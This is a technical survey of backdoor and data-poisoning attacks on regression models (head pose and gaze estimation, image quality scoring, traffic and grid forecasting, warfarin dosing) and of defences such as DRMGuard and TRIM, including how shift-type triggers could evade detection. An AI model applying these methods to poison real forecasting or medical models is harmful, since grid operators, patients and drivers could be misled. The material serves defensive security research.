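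A backdoor with a fixed target may need very little poisoned data. In *Backdoor attacks on deep regresion models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Coster (2025) coloured one corner pixel green and set the target head pose to a yaw of 90 degrees. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the average error from the target was 0.57 degrees. The unpoisoned model's ordinary error was higher, at 1.70 degrees, presumably because a head pose is harder to learn than a constant. At 0.5%, or about 530 images, the triggered error was still only 2.2 degrees. A small checkerboard that moved around the image needed more poisoned images, and at the same rate it missed by 18 degrees. Below 0.5% the figures are erratic. The green pixel missed by 12.6 degrees at 0.3% but by only 5.1 at 0.1%, which may be noise because Coster reports one training run per setting.

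A fixed target can also be a range. *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025), another Delft thesis, counts any predicted pose within 10 degrees of facing forward on all three angles as a success, since exam software would accept all of them. This success rate includes students who were facing forward anyway, so Gulyás adds a second measure that counts only images whose prediction moves into the range when the trigger appears. It serves the same purpose as the implanted effect in forecasting. Attacks that changed the labels did consistently better than attacks that didn't.

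Styslavski's formulation, in which the trigger applies a chosen function g to the output f₀(x) of a clean model, is more general than any of these experiments:

f(A(x)) ≈ g(f₀(x))

An attacker who controls training needs only one procedure for every choice of g, which inserts the trigger and applies g to the label.

The thesis tests only one g, which sets yaw and roll to zero and pitch to "+1 rad", or about 57 degrees. This could mean adding one radian to the pitch or replacing the pitch with one radian. Replacing is more likely, because the thesis's count of false alarms excludes images whose true pose is already within 5 degrees of the target. If g added one radian, the target pitch would always be about 57 degrees from the true pitch, so there would be no such images to exclude.

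The trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, which Styslavski took from WaNet, an attack on classifiers. The training data also includes correctly labeled images with other, random warps. Including them cut the share of randomly warped images that set off the backdoor from 44% to 0.12%. The backdoor put 99.8% of triggered predictions within 5 degrees of the target, and the error on clean images was 1.6 degrees.

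Further training on clean images cut the attack's success rate on a similar model from 99.9% to 0.4%, but the trigger probably still moved predictions by several degrees. Triggered predictions were 44 degrees from the target on average, compared with 58 degrees for a model whose warp had been too faint to learn. The success rate misses this shift because it counts only predictions within 5 degrees of the target. Styslavski also had far more clean data than a typical buyer would.

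### A trigger whose strength sets the shift

*Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* describes a backdoor with an adjustable absolute shift. It attacks models that rate photographs from 0 to 100, in imitation of the average score that human viewers would give. The attacker chooses a strength α between −1 and 1, and the model trains towards

y + 40α

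where y is the true score. At α = 0.5 the trigger should add 20 points, and at α = −1 it should take off 40. The researchers say this can move the output to any value the attacker wants, which is too strong, since a photograph that scores 30 can reach 70 at most.

These models score several random crops of a photograph and average the results, so a crop could easily miss a patch in one corner. The attack therefore spreads its trigger across the whole image. It divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It adds α times the same fixed pattern to 64 of the middle frequencies in every block, then converts the blocks back into pixels. It uses the middle frequencies because changes to the coarsest waves would be too visible and changes to the finest are less robust. At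 full strength, the alteration has a typical size of 8 brightness levels out of 255 on the LIVEC dataset and 4 on KonIQ-10k.

The attacker trains a substitute model on the images chosen for poisoning, then searches for the faint pattern that changes its scores most. This pattern probably changes an unpoisoned model's scores too, but the researchers report no results for that case. Most of the effect must still come from the poisoning, because an earlier method with a hand-designed pattern in the same frequencies did nearly as well when the attacker could change labels.

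Changing labels has a drawback, since someone who compares the photographs with their scores may notice. A second version leaves every label alone and derives the strength of the trigger from it:

α = (y − 50) / 40

The attacker adds the trigger at a strength of 0.75 to a photograph with a score of 80, and at −0.5 to one with a score of 30. The attacker also alters each photograph faintly so that the substitute model would rate it near 50. The first photograph's content then suggests a score near 50 while its label is 80, so the model being trained can reduce its error by relying on the trigger.

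This is compatible with the result of Obioma and colleagues that a model learns no backdoor when the average label change is zero, because their formula also includes a term for the natural target given the input. The attacker chooses the trigger's strength based on the label, so the trigger carries information about the label, and the shift comes from the natural-target term.

The next table covers three models and both datasets, with 20% of the training images poisoned. "Miss" is the average gap between the shift the attacker wanted and the change the trigger made, over twenty strengths from −1 to 1. A trigger with no effect would have a miss of 22 points. Clean error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, and its "attacked" column refers to the version with altered labels.

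| Model and dataset | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, attacked | Miss, altered labels | Miss, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA, LIVEC | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| HyperIQA, KonIQ-10k | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| DBCNN, LIVEC | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| DBCNN, KonIQ-10k | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| TReS, LIVEC | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| TReS, KonIQ-10k | 19.2 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 14.6 |

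With altered labels, the trigger produced between 56% and 93% of the intended shift on average. Control was worst for strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, where the trigger is faint and harder for the model to recognise. The attack is therefore better at large shifts than at the small ones that would be hardest to notice. It also needs many poisoned images. On KonIQ-10k, the gap between HyperIQA's intended and actual shifts rose from 6.4 points to 8.4 when the share of poisoned images was cut to 10%, and to 11.3 when it was cut to 5%. The version with true labels is much weaker on KonIQ-10k, perhaps because that dataset is larger and the model can learn more from its clean images.

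The researchers tried two defences on the HyperIQA model with the LIVEC dataset. Further training with a fifth of the clean training images raised the miss by only about 2 points. Pruning 40% of the channels in one layer had little effect on the backdoor and made the clean scores noticeably worse. They didn't try a defence that reconstructs the trigger, saying that the well-known ones are for classifiers.

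### How DRMGuard looks for a trigger

A gaze model has no classes to search one at a time, and searching each possible gaze direction instead would be slow. If each of the two angles could take 90 values, one degree apart, there would be 8,100 targets to try. DRMGuard takes 16 minutes for a single search, so at that rate trying them all would take 90 days.

Du and colleagues avoid the list by measuring how much the outputs vary. A fixed-target trigger makes the outputs for different faces nearly identical, so their variance is close to zero whatever the target is. The defender can search for a small change to the images that makes the outputs alike, then read the target from those outputs.

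The defender needs the model and a set of clean images. A second network, the generator, turns each image x into an altered image x′, so the change can differ from image to image. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

λ₁ Var(f(x′)) + average of ‖x′ − x‖₁ + λ₂ R

The first term is the variance of the outputs, averaged over the two or three angles. The second is the size of the change, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels. R comes from the model's internal features, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms.

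R depends on how a regressor computes its answer. The last layer receives a list of features h and computes each output as

w·h + b = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between the features and the layer's weights w. The weights and b are the same for every image, so an output can stay constant only if the length of h and the angle θ barely vary, or if their variations have little effect. Du and colleagues measured both on models with known backdoors. Across four attacks and two datasets, the variance of the angles on triggered images was never more than about 8% of its value on clean images. The lengths were less consistent, and in one gaze model they varied more than twice as much with the trigger as without it. In that model the angles were close to 90 degrees, where the cosine is near zero and the length hardly matters. R is therefore the variance of the angles on altered images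 divided by their variance on clean ones, and the search tries to make it small.

Blotting out the eyes is the easiest way to make all gaze predictions alike, and it works on a clean model too. DRMGuard therefore measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel and discourages changes to the most sensitive ones, so that the search also covers the rest of the image. Removing either of the two additions made the detector flag all ten clean models in the test.

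Finally, DRMGuard flags the model if the average change is less than 3% of the largest total pixel value of any clean image. A backdoored model should need only a small change, because the trigger already shifts its output.

### Detection rates and the 3% cut-off

Du and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten with a WaNet backdoor on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
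|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | Gaze | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| ColumbiaGaze | Gaze | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Biwi Kinect | Head pose | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Pandora | Head pose | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 85% |

The accuracy on MPIIFaceGaze was also 95% for three other attacks, and for models with two triggers, each with its own fixed target. The result for ColumbiaGaze is poor, because a buyer who tested a clean model would have a 40% chance of a false alarm, judging by these ten.

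To compare DRMGuard with existing methods, the researchers adapted two classifier defences, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, so that they also search for the unknown target. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across all four attacks on MPIIFaceGaze combined, Neural Cleanse scored 0.38, FeatureRE 0.60 and DRMGuard 1.00. DRMGuard's perfect score means that every backdoored model needed a smaller change than every clean one, so the false alarm on MPIIFaceGaze occurred because the cut-off was too high.

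*SecureGaze*, which applies nearly the same method to gaze, explains where the 3% comes from. Du and colleagues ran the search on ten clean MPIIFaceGaze models and set the cut-off two standard deviations below the average change. If the changes follow a normal curve, about 2% of clean models should fall below it. But in larger tests on the same dataset, SecureGaze flagged three of 20 clean models and DRMGuard flagged five of 30. Ten models are probably too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

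The main SecureGaze tests covered five attacks on two gaze datasets. The detector missed one of 200 backdoored models and flagged five of 40 clean ones. It also classified all 80 head-pose models correctly, including those trained on Pandora, where DRMGuard had missed three of ten. But the researchers had raised the cut-off from 3% to 5% for head pose, which may account for much of the improvement. Lowering the weight λ₂ from 800 to 600 on MPIIFaceGaze raised the number of clean models flagged from three of 20 to eleven. A defender with a new kind of model would have to find good settings without known backdoors to test them on, though training some clean models would give a basis for the cut-off.

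The researchers acknowledge that a fixed cut-off also helps attackers who use large triggers. Rain over the whole photograph is one such trigger, although DRMGuard caught all ten models in a test with another blended pattern.

### Repair, and an attacker who knows the defence

Once DRMGuard has flagged a model, the defender uses the generator to make triggered copies of the clean images, gives the copies their correct labels and continues training on both sets. This table shows the results, in degrees, for one gaze model with a WaNet backdoor. Before the repair, the model's error on clean images was 2.3 degrees.

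| Repair | Distance from attacker's target | Error against true gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| Further training on clean images only | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| DRMGuard | 15.4 | 3.3 |

Pruning fails here, as it did for crowd counting, which fits the argument that every feature contributes to a regressor's output. Plain further training works surprisingly well, and reconstructing the trigger improves on it by only one degree. The defender's clean images were a random tenth of the original dataset, about 4,500 pictures of the same 15 people as in the training set. This is a favorable test for both methods, which might work less well for a buyer with only photographs of other people in other lighting.

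The repair also worked against the white tape. Afterwards the volunteers' estimated gaze was on average between 7.6 and 16.6 degrees from the attacker's target, close to the distances without tape.

An attacker who knows the method can try to hide the concentrated angles. Du and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training that pushes R towards one, its value when triggered and clean images have equally varied angles. With a small weight on this penalty, the backdoor became less precise (5.7 degrees from the target instead of 1.5) and DRMGuard's accuracy stayed at 95%. For *SecureGaze* they tried a weight fifty times larger, and DRMGuard's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%. If the detector still flagged the same three clean models, it caught only 10 of the 20 backdoored ones.

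They regard this stronger version as ineffective because its predictions were 10.8 degrees from the target. That is fair if the attacker needs one exact direction. But the predictions were also 12.8 degrees from the true gaze, several times the model's usual error, which could be enough to mislead a driver-monitoring system.

### Why a shift could escape the search

All the published DRMGuard and SecureGaze tests use fixed targets. Du and colleagues cite the crowd-counting attack as an example of a fixed output, but it multiplies the count. This matters for a method that searches for low variance because, as with a regression version of STRIP, only a fixed target brings the variance to zero. For a trigger of constant strength, an absolute shift leaves the variance unchanged, and a relative shift that multiplies the output by m multiplies the variance by m².

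Three photographs with quality scores of 30, 50 and 70 show the effect.

| Backdoor | Scores with the trigger | Variance compared with clean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 0 |
| Plus 20 | 50, 70, 90 | unchanged |
| Times 1.2 | 36, 60, 84 | 1.44 times |

A trigger that adds 20 points to every output leaves the spread of the outputs unchanged, and one that multiplies them by 1.2 widens it. Neither helps the search make the outputs alike. The search would have to do that in some other way, as it does on a clean model, so the backdoored model would probably pass. This is a deduction, not an experimental result.

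A relative shift with a small m is an exception because it does shrink the variance. A crowd-counting backdoor with a ratio of 0.2 would leave only 4% of it. The generator can also treat each image differently. With the scalable trigger, it could add 20 points to the photograph that scores 30 and subtract 20 from the one that scores 70, which would bring all three to 50. In theory, then, DRMGuard might catch the most flexible of these attacks.

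Even when the backdoor adds a constant amount to predictions, the generator could bring them closer together by inserting the trigger only into images with low predictions. This helps little when the shift is small. If predicted house prices follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200,000 dollars, inserting a trigger that adds 30,000 dollars in this way lowers the variance by about 11%, a weak signal for a search designed to find a drop almost to zero.

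The angles should also reveal less. The penalty that spread them out made the fixed-target backdoor imprecise, because varied angles make it harder to keep the output constant. An attacker who trains towards y + D wants outputs as varied as the clean ones, so this conflict doesn't arise and the penalty isn't needed.

A defender could search for a consistent change instead of a consistent output, by minimising the variance of f(x′) − f(x). The variance would be close to zero for an absolute shift, and also for a relative shift if the defender took logarithms of the outputs first. The search would also need a minimum average change, since leaving every image alone gives a variance of exactly zero. Detection would still be limited, because the quality-score attack starts from a faint pattern that moves the scores of a model with no backdoor. The defender would therefore need to know how large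 a pattern it takes to produce the same shift in clean models.

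## Forecasting models, 2024 to 2026: triggers that change a predicted series

A forecasting model learns from one long record, such as months of traffic counts, and the values it has to predict soon become the history for later predictions. Altering one stretch of the record therefore changes many training examples at once, whereas an attacker can change one photograph's label in an image model's training data without affecting any other example. The first backdoor attack on forecasting models, BackTime, appeared in 2024. Later attacks altered much longer forecasts, delayed the trigger's effect, or produced false forecasts chosen for the damage they would do to an electricity network.

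### One altered interval, many training windows

A forecasting model reads the last L steps of one or more series (channels) and predicts the next H steps. To train it, the developer slides a window of L + H steps along the record, one step at a time. The first L steps of each window are the input and the other H are the target. If an attacker alters k steps in a row, the number of windows that contain at least one of them is, as Obioma and colleagues note,

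L + H + k − 1

With a 12-step history and a 12-step forecast, a single altered value appears in 24 training windows. BackTime alters 11 steps at a time, four for the trigger and seven for the false values that follow it, so each alteration appears in 34 windows, which don't all train the model to do the same thing.

| Altered steps in the history | Windows | Altered steps in the training target |
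|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Some or all of the 11 |
| The start of the trigger | 3 | The rest of the trigger and all the false values |
| The whole trigger | 9 | All seven false values in one window, some in six, none in two |
| Only later altered steps | 10 | None |

Only one window in 34 pairs the complete trigger with the complete run of false values. The 12 windows in the first row work against the attacker, because they train the model to predict false values after an ordinary history.

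The overlap also makes poisoning rates misleading. BackTime's standard setting poisons 3% of the time steps in 30% of the channels, but the 3% counts only the steps where an alteration starts. The training portion of PEMS03, a set of California traffic counts, has about 15,700 steps, so 3% is about 470 starting points. Each alteration lasts 11 steps, so the attacker could be rewriting a third of every attacked channel, or a tenth of all the training values. The true share is lower if the alterations overlap.

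### How BackTime poisons a series

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can read and rewrite the training series. The attacker first chooses any channels that seem worth controlling, then trains an ordinary forecasting model on the clean series and selects the 3% of time steps where its predictions are worst.

This rule came from an experiment on PEMS03. Lin and colleagues sorted the time steps into ten groups by the clean model's error, then planted the same simple trigger and false values in one group at a time. The attack worked best in the groups with the largest errors. Perhaps past values are less useful for predicting the next ones at those times, so the trigger can change the forecast more easily.

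The attacker then trains a second network to generate the triggers. It takes as input the six time steps before each trigger and a graph of which channels have similar slow movements, since a trigger that works on one traffic sensor may well work on a similar one. The network produces four values per channel, and a scaling function keeps each within 0.2 standard deviations of the last untouched value.

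The attacker alternates between training a stand-in for the victim's model on the poisoned series and adjusting the generator to bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the false values. When adjusting the generator, the attacker counts only windows whose history contains the whole trigger, and reduces their weight from 1 to 1/7 as fewer false values remain to be forecast. A penalty also pushes the sum of each channel's four trigger offsets towards zero, so that the trigger rises and falls like ordinary noise.

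Once the victim has trained on the poisoned series, the attacker has to insert a trigger into the live data. The trigger generator uses only values from before the trigger, because the attacker must choose each false reading before the real one reaches the forecasting system.

### False values that start from the latest level

Write t for the first step of the forecast. The trigger fills the four steps before t, so the last untouched value is X[t − 5]. BackTime sets

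X[t − 4], …, X[t − 1] = X[t − 5] + g

X[t], …, X[t + 6] = X[t − 5] + p

where g holds the four trigger offsets and p is a set shape of seven offsets, such as a cone that rises and falls back. No offset in p exceeds 0.4 standard deviations of the training data.

The attack adds the cone to the sensor's last count, whereas an absolute shift adds a set amount to whatever the model would have predicted. Suppose the cone peaks at 40 vehicles and the sensor last counted 200, so the false values peak at 240. If the model would have predicted steady traffic of 200, the cone raises the forecast by 40 at its peak. If the model would have predicted a rush-hour climb to 260, the same cone lowers the forecast by 20.

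The two kinds of shift coincide when the best forecast of a series is its latest value. This is roughly true of many market prices over short periods, so the same method would add a nearly constant amount to a price forecast.

### BackTime's clean error and attack error

Lin and colleagues tested BackTime on three sets of traffic counts, a set of 21 weather measurements, and ETTm1, which records the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer. The table shows the mean absolute error averaged over three forecasting networks, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer. The attack error is the difference between the forecasts and the attacker's false values. For the unattacked models, Lin and colleagues used inputs without a trigger.

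| Dataset | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, BackTime | Attack error, no attack | Attack error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (transformer) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, triggered forecasts were about as close to the false values as ordinary forecasts were to the true ones. Clean error on the weather data fell by a third, which is odd because poisoning shouldn't improve a model that much. The weather series contains codes for missing readings, which a model would predict badly. BackTime alters the data at the times the model predicts worst, so it may have overwritten some of these codes and accidentally cleaned the training data.

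The benefit of generating triggers is less clear. Lin and colleagues also tried one fixed random trigger, planted at random times. With TimesNet on PEMS03, it did not bring forecasts closer to the false values. The distance was 29.3, compared with 28.6 for the unattacked model and 20.8 for BackTime. With FEDformer on the same dataset, the distance was 15.7 for the random trigger and 14.1 for BackTime. With FEDformer on PEMS04, the random trigger did much better than BackTime, at 16.7 against 25.9, which contradicts the paper's statement that BackTime beat every alternative on that dataset with every network.

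Later results also suggest that a simple trigger can be enough. Obioma and colleagues ran DEBA-MTS, an attack that combines one fixed trigger with BackTime's false values, against FEDformer on five datasets. Its implanted effect ranged from 0.60 to almost 1. BackTime's implanted effect averaged 0.644 in their tests on five datasets and six networks.

### From an hour ahead to a month ahead

Twelve steps of the traffic data cover only one hour. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that read 96 steps and forecast between 96 and 720 steps. With hourly data, 720 steps cover 30 days. A short trigger has less influence over such a long forecast, and the false values are a tiny part of the training data. In a dataset with 321 channels, a 96-step forecast contains 30,816 numbers, and *BadTime* falsifies 52 of them.

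Xiang and colleagues overcome this by giving their attacker more power. The victim sends its data and its choice of model to a training service that the attacker runs. The attacker can't change the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect, but controls everything else about training. Their attack, BadTime, can therefore alter individual windows as the training program reads them. Neighbouring windows stay clean, so the count of L + H + k − 1 no longer applies.

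The attack poisons 10% of the windows by default. Of these, 30% are the windows whose true continuation is most similar to the false one, and the other 70% are those whose true continuation is least similar. The second group forces the model to rely on the trigger, because the rest of the history is consistent with a different forecast. The trigger occupies 14 steps in each of two channels, which the attacker selects for their influence on the target channel. The attacker places each part between 14 and 50 steps before the forecast begins, where its channel's past movements correlate best with later movements in the target. The training loss averages the errors on the false values separately, so the attacker can set their weight regardless of how rare they are.

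The next table gives results for TimesNet on ETTh1, an hourly transformer dataset, in standardised units.

| Steps forecast | Attack error, no attack | Attack error, BackTime | Attack error, BadTime | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 | 0.424 | 0.435 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.474 |
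| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 | 0.493 | 0.508 |

On 96-step forecasts, the average attack error across seven datasets and six networks was 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime, and BadTime raised clean error by only 0.7%. BadTime also works on 720-step forecasts, but the false curve fills only the first 396 steps (55%). The attack error also includes the remaining steps, where the model is supposed to predict the true values.

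Much of the advantage of Xiang and colleagues' attack over BackTime comes from controlling the training. When they replaced their loss with a standard one, the attack error on 96-step forecasts rose from 0.312 to 0.561, averaged over three runs. They also say that BackTime poisons the times when the model's predictions are closest to the false values, whereas Lin and colleagues choose the times with the largest errors. If the comparison used the wrong rule, it may have understated BackTime's performance.

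BadTime also removes the dependence on the latest value. According to its formula, every triggered input gets the same false curve, which makes BadTime a fixed-target attack. A forecast that suddenly jumps from the current level to that curve could look strange to anyone who plots it.

### A trigger that sets its own delay

In BackTime, the false values begin as soon as the trigger ends, and at the same moment in every channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TDBA, an attack that gives each channel its own delay, so that a trigger can, for example, make a model predict congestion on a side road first and on the main road later. The trigger generator receives the intended delay as a smooth curve that peaks at the step where the false values should start, and it learns to produce a different trigger for each delay. The victim's model learns to infer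 the delay from the trigger.

The attack depends on the position signal. Removing it raised the attack error from 16.9 to 30.6 with Autoformer on PEMS03. The table compares attack errors, averaged over three networks and measured only where the false values should appear. TDBA has two versions, one that uses the same kind of generator as BackTime and one that works backwards from the false values to a history that could have preceded them.

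| Dataset | BackTime | TDBA, BackTime-style generator | TDBA, backwards generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
| PEMS04 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
| PEMS08 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
| Weather | 23.22 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| ETTh1 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

BackTime was unlikely to do well in this comparison. Liu and colleagues trained it separately for each delay and averaged the results. The test inputs had random delays that varied by channel, and a model that has learned one delay can't match the others.

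A run of seven false values in a 12-step forecast can be delayed by at most five steps, which is five hours on the hourly ETTh1 data but only 25 minutes on the traffic data. The paper's introduction describes an attacker who delays congestion by an hour on one road and by two and a half hours on others. Those delays would require longer traffic forecasts than the one-hour forecasts in the experiments.

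### False forecasts chosen for the damage they do

When the attack error is low, the model predicts what the attacker chose, but the false forecast may not change any decision. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for local electricity networks, whose operators use forecasts of power from sources such as solar panels to schedule batteries, voltage controls and vehicle charging. Its attack, GridTroj, starts from the operator's scheduling problem and works back to the forecast.

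The attacker first divides the day-long forecast into segments, scales each one up or down by as much as 30%, and solves the scheduling problem again to find the segment where an error costs most. The attacker then searches past data for the real stretches that would do the most damage in that segment, and adjusts them slightly to increase the damage while keeping them physically possible. Starting from real data helps avoid giveaways such as solar power at night. The attacker selects channels by the same measure of damage and places the trigger in the parts of the history that a clean model relies on most for that segment.

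Chen and colleagues used DDRE-33, a public dataset of network conditions at 15-minute steps, and simulated four standard test networks with 13 to 123 connection points. They solved each scheduling problem with the attacked forecast, applied the resulting schedule to the actual conditions, and compared the outcome with that of the best possible schedule. The operator minimises power losses and voltage problems in the first task, operating cost in the second, and all of these in the third, which also adds electric-vehicle charging. The table averages results across the four networks and treats the reported gaps as fractions of the best result.

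| Task | Measure | No attack | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Excess over the best result | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Voltage control | Voltage violations | 0.12% | 0.43% | 0.58% | 0.80% |
| Cost | Excess over the best result | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Cost | Voltage violations | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| Combined | Excess over the best result | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |
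| Combined | Voltage violations | 0.14% | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.48% |

Nearly all of GridTroj's advantage over BackTime comes from planning the attack according to the damage it would do. When Chen and colleagues replaced GridTroj's choice of false values, times, channels and training examples with BackTime's rules, the excess in the combined task fell from 27.8% to 17.7%, almost the same as for BackTime itself. BackTime's simple shapes still did considerable harm, even though it uses no information about the network. On ordinary inputs, models attacked with GridTroj had a mean absolute error 4% to 16% higher than a clean model's, depending on the network.

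One case study covers a day of the combined task. The trigger makes the model overestimate solar power, so the operator's schedule doesn't charge the batteries enough in advance. The network then has to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging in the evening. Voltage-control settings hardly change. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator couldn't reduce vehicle charging, the solver found no workable schedule.

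### What each attacker has to control

All four attacks need access twice, first to the training data or the training process and later to the live inputs.

| Attack | Access in training | Access at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Reads and rewrites the training series | Writes four steps in each attacked channel, just before the forecast |
| TDBA | Reads and rewrites the training series, without knowing the victim's model | Same as BackTime |
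| BadTime | Runs the training, but can't change the architecture | Overwrites 14 steps in each of two channels, up to 50 steps before the forecast |
| GridTroj | Sees the inputs and outputs of the forecasting model and of the scheduling problem | Writes a trigger at one or more points in the last one to seven days |

The second kind of access can be harder to get than it seems. In the experiments on PEMS03, BackTime alters 30 per cent of the channels, or 107 traffic sensors, for 20 minutes. BadTime alters only two channels but may place the trigger well before the forecast, so on hourly data the attacker has to plan up to two days ahead or rewrite readings that the victim has already stored.

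Chen and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training details, but their procedure trains the forecasting model together with the trigger generator, using a custom loss function. They say an attacker could instead upload the poisoned data for someone else to train on, but their main results don't test this separately. The attacker must also solve the operator's scheduling problem many times, which requires either detailed knowledge of the network or repeated access to the operator's software.

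### One dataset with market prices

Lin et al., Liu et al. and Xiang et al. mention finance as an application, but only BadTime was tested on market prices. BackTime and TDBA were tested on traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. GridTroj's scheduling tasks include electricity tariffs, but its models forecast physical quantities such as solar output.

BadTime's price data are the daily exchange rates of eight currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2016. The models take 96 days of rates as input and forecast the next 96. The attack error, averaged over the six networks, was 0.549 without an attack, 0.508 with BackTime and 0.196 with BadTime. A backdoor can control a forecast of market prices, at least by this measure.

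The trigger would be harder to use in a real market. It replaces 14 days of values in each of two exchange rates, and a bank could compare these with another provider's figures. The attack's smoothness penalty also does not apply to changes of up to 0.8 standardised units between steps, which would be a very large daily move for a currency whose rate has varied over many years. Xiang and colleagues report only forecast errors on this dataset and simulate no trades, so they do not estimate what an attacker could earn.

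## Evidence from finance, insurance and medicine

No one seems to have published a backdoor attack on a model that predicts loan interest rates, house prices or drug doses. Researchers have demonstrated a cruder attack on these models, availability poisoning, which makes a model inaccurate for everyone. The evidence is better for insurance, where researchers in a 2024 study planted patterns that lower the predicted claims of customers who match them.

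### Poisoned interest rates, house prices and doses

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. The researchers used three public datasets: 5,700 patients on the blood thinner warfarin, where the model predicts each patient's dose; 887,383 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, where it predicts the interest rate; and 1,460 house sales. They took about 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third of them, and added false records until these made up between 4% and 20% of the training set, or about 20 to 100 records.

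The attack has no trigger. The attacker searches for the false records that most increase the trained model's MSE on clean data, changing each record in small steps and retraining along the way. On the house data, with a form of linear regression called LASSO, the best attack raised the MSE to 0.369, compared with 0.054 for an older method adapted from classification. Prices ran from 0 to 1, so an MSE of 0.369 means a typical error of about 61% of the price range. The attacks had less effect on interest rate predictions, where the best one gave an MSE of 0.038, a typical error of 19% of the range, compared with 0.027 for the older method. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that false records do less damage there because the loan data already fit a straight line poorly.

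For warfarin, they worked out how far the predicted doses moved when a fifth of the training data was false.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge regression) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles. For at least half of the patients, the poisoned model changed the dose by more than 100%, which means it either more than doubled the dose or recommended a negative one. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses still changed by at least 75%.

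A hospital that compared such a model with its own prescriptions would soon notice the errors. Jagielski and colleagues mention that an attacker could instead aim for errors only on chosen inputs, as a backdoor does, but they leave this to future work.

### Throwing out the records that fit worst

Their defence, TRIM, trains only on the records that the model fits best. The defender decides how many records, n, to trust. The algorithm fits a model, ranks all the records by the size of their residuals, keeps the n smallest, fits again, and repeats until the result settles. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ and the subset I that together minimise the training loss L:

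min L(D_I, θ) over θ and I, where I contains n records

Across all attacks, models and datasets, the median rise in MSE with TRIM was only 6.1%, but the rise exceeded 27.2% for a fifth of the attacks. The researchers disclose that an earlier version of the paper reported better results because of a bug in the code.

A theorem also bounds TRIM's error when an attacker adds αn false records to n honest ones. If the algorithm finds the best possible solution, the model's MSE on at least (1 − α)n of the honest records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. For α = 0.2, the factor is 1.25. The algorithm doesn't always find the best solution, and on one dataset the factor reached 2.39.

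None of this helps much against a backdoor. The theorem limits the error on honest records, which a backdoor leaves low anyway. Ranking records by residual may not help either, because a network that has learned a trigger predicts the false targets accurately, so the poisoned records have small residuals and TRIM would keep them. TRIM should do better when the model is too simple to learn the trigger, because the poisoned records then still fit badly. These are deductions, since Jagielski and colleagues did not test triggers.

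Later work on poisoned regression has mostly studied smaller, better-hidden damage. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) returned to the warfarin data. It came from 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7% each. They assumed an attacker who controls 2% of the data and knows nothing about the model. The attacker takes realistic patient records with doses near one end of the permitted range and changes each dose to the other end. The median error of seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by 21%.

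The poisoning hardly affected one of the seven models, Huber regression, which uses much the same loss as Smooth L1. Its error rose from 8.40 to 8.46. In the 2018 experiments, the same method had sometimes done far worse than no defence at all. The results probably differ because of the kind of poisoned data used. Müller and colleagues' false doses are extreme, and the Huber loss gives extreme values less weight, whereas Jagielski and colleagues designed their false records to resemble genuine ones.

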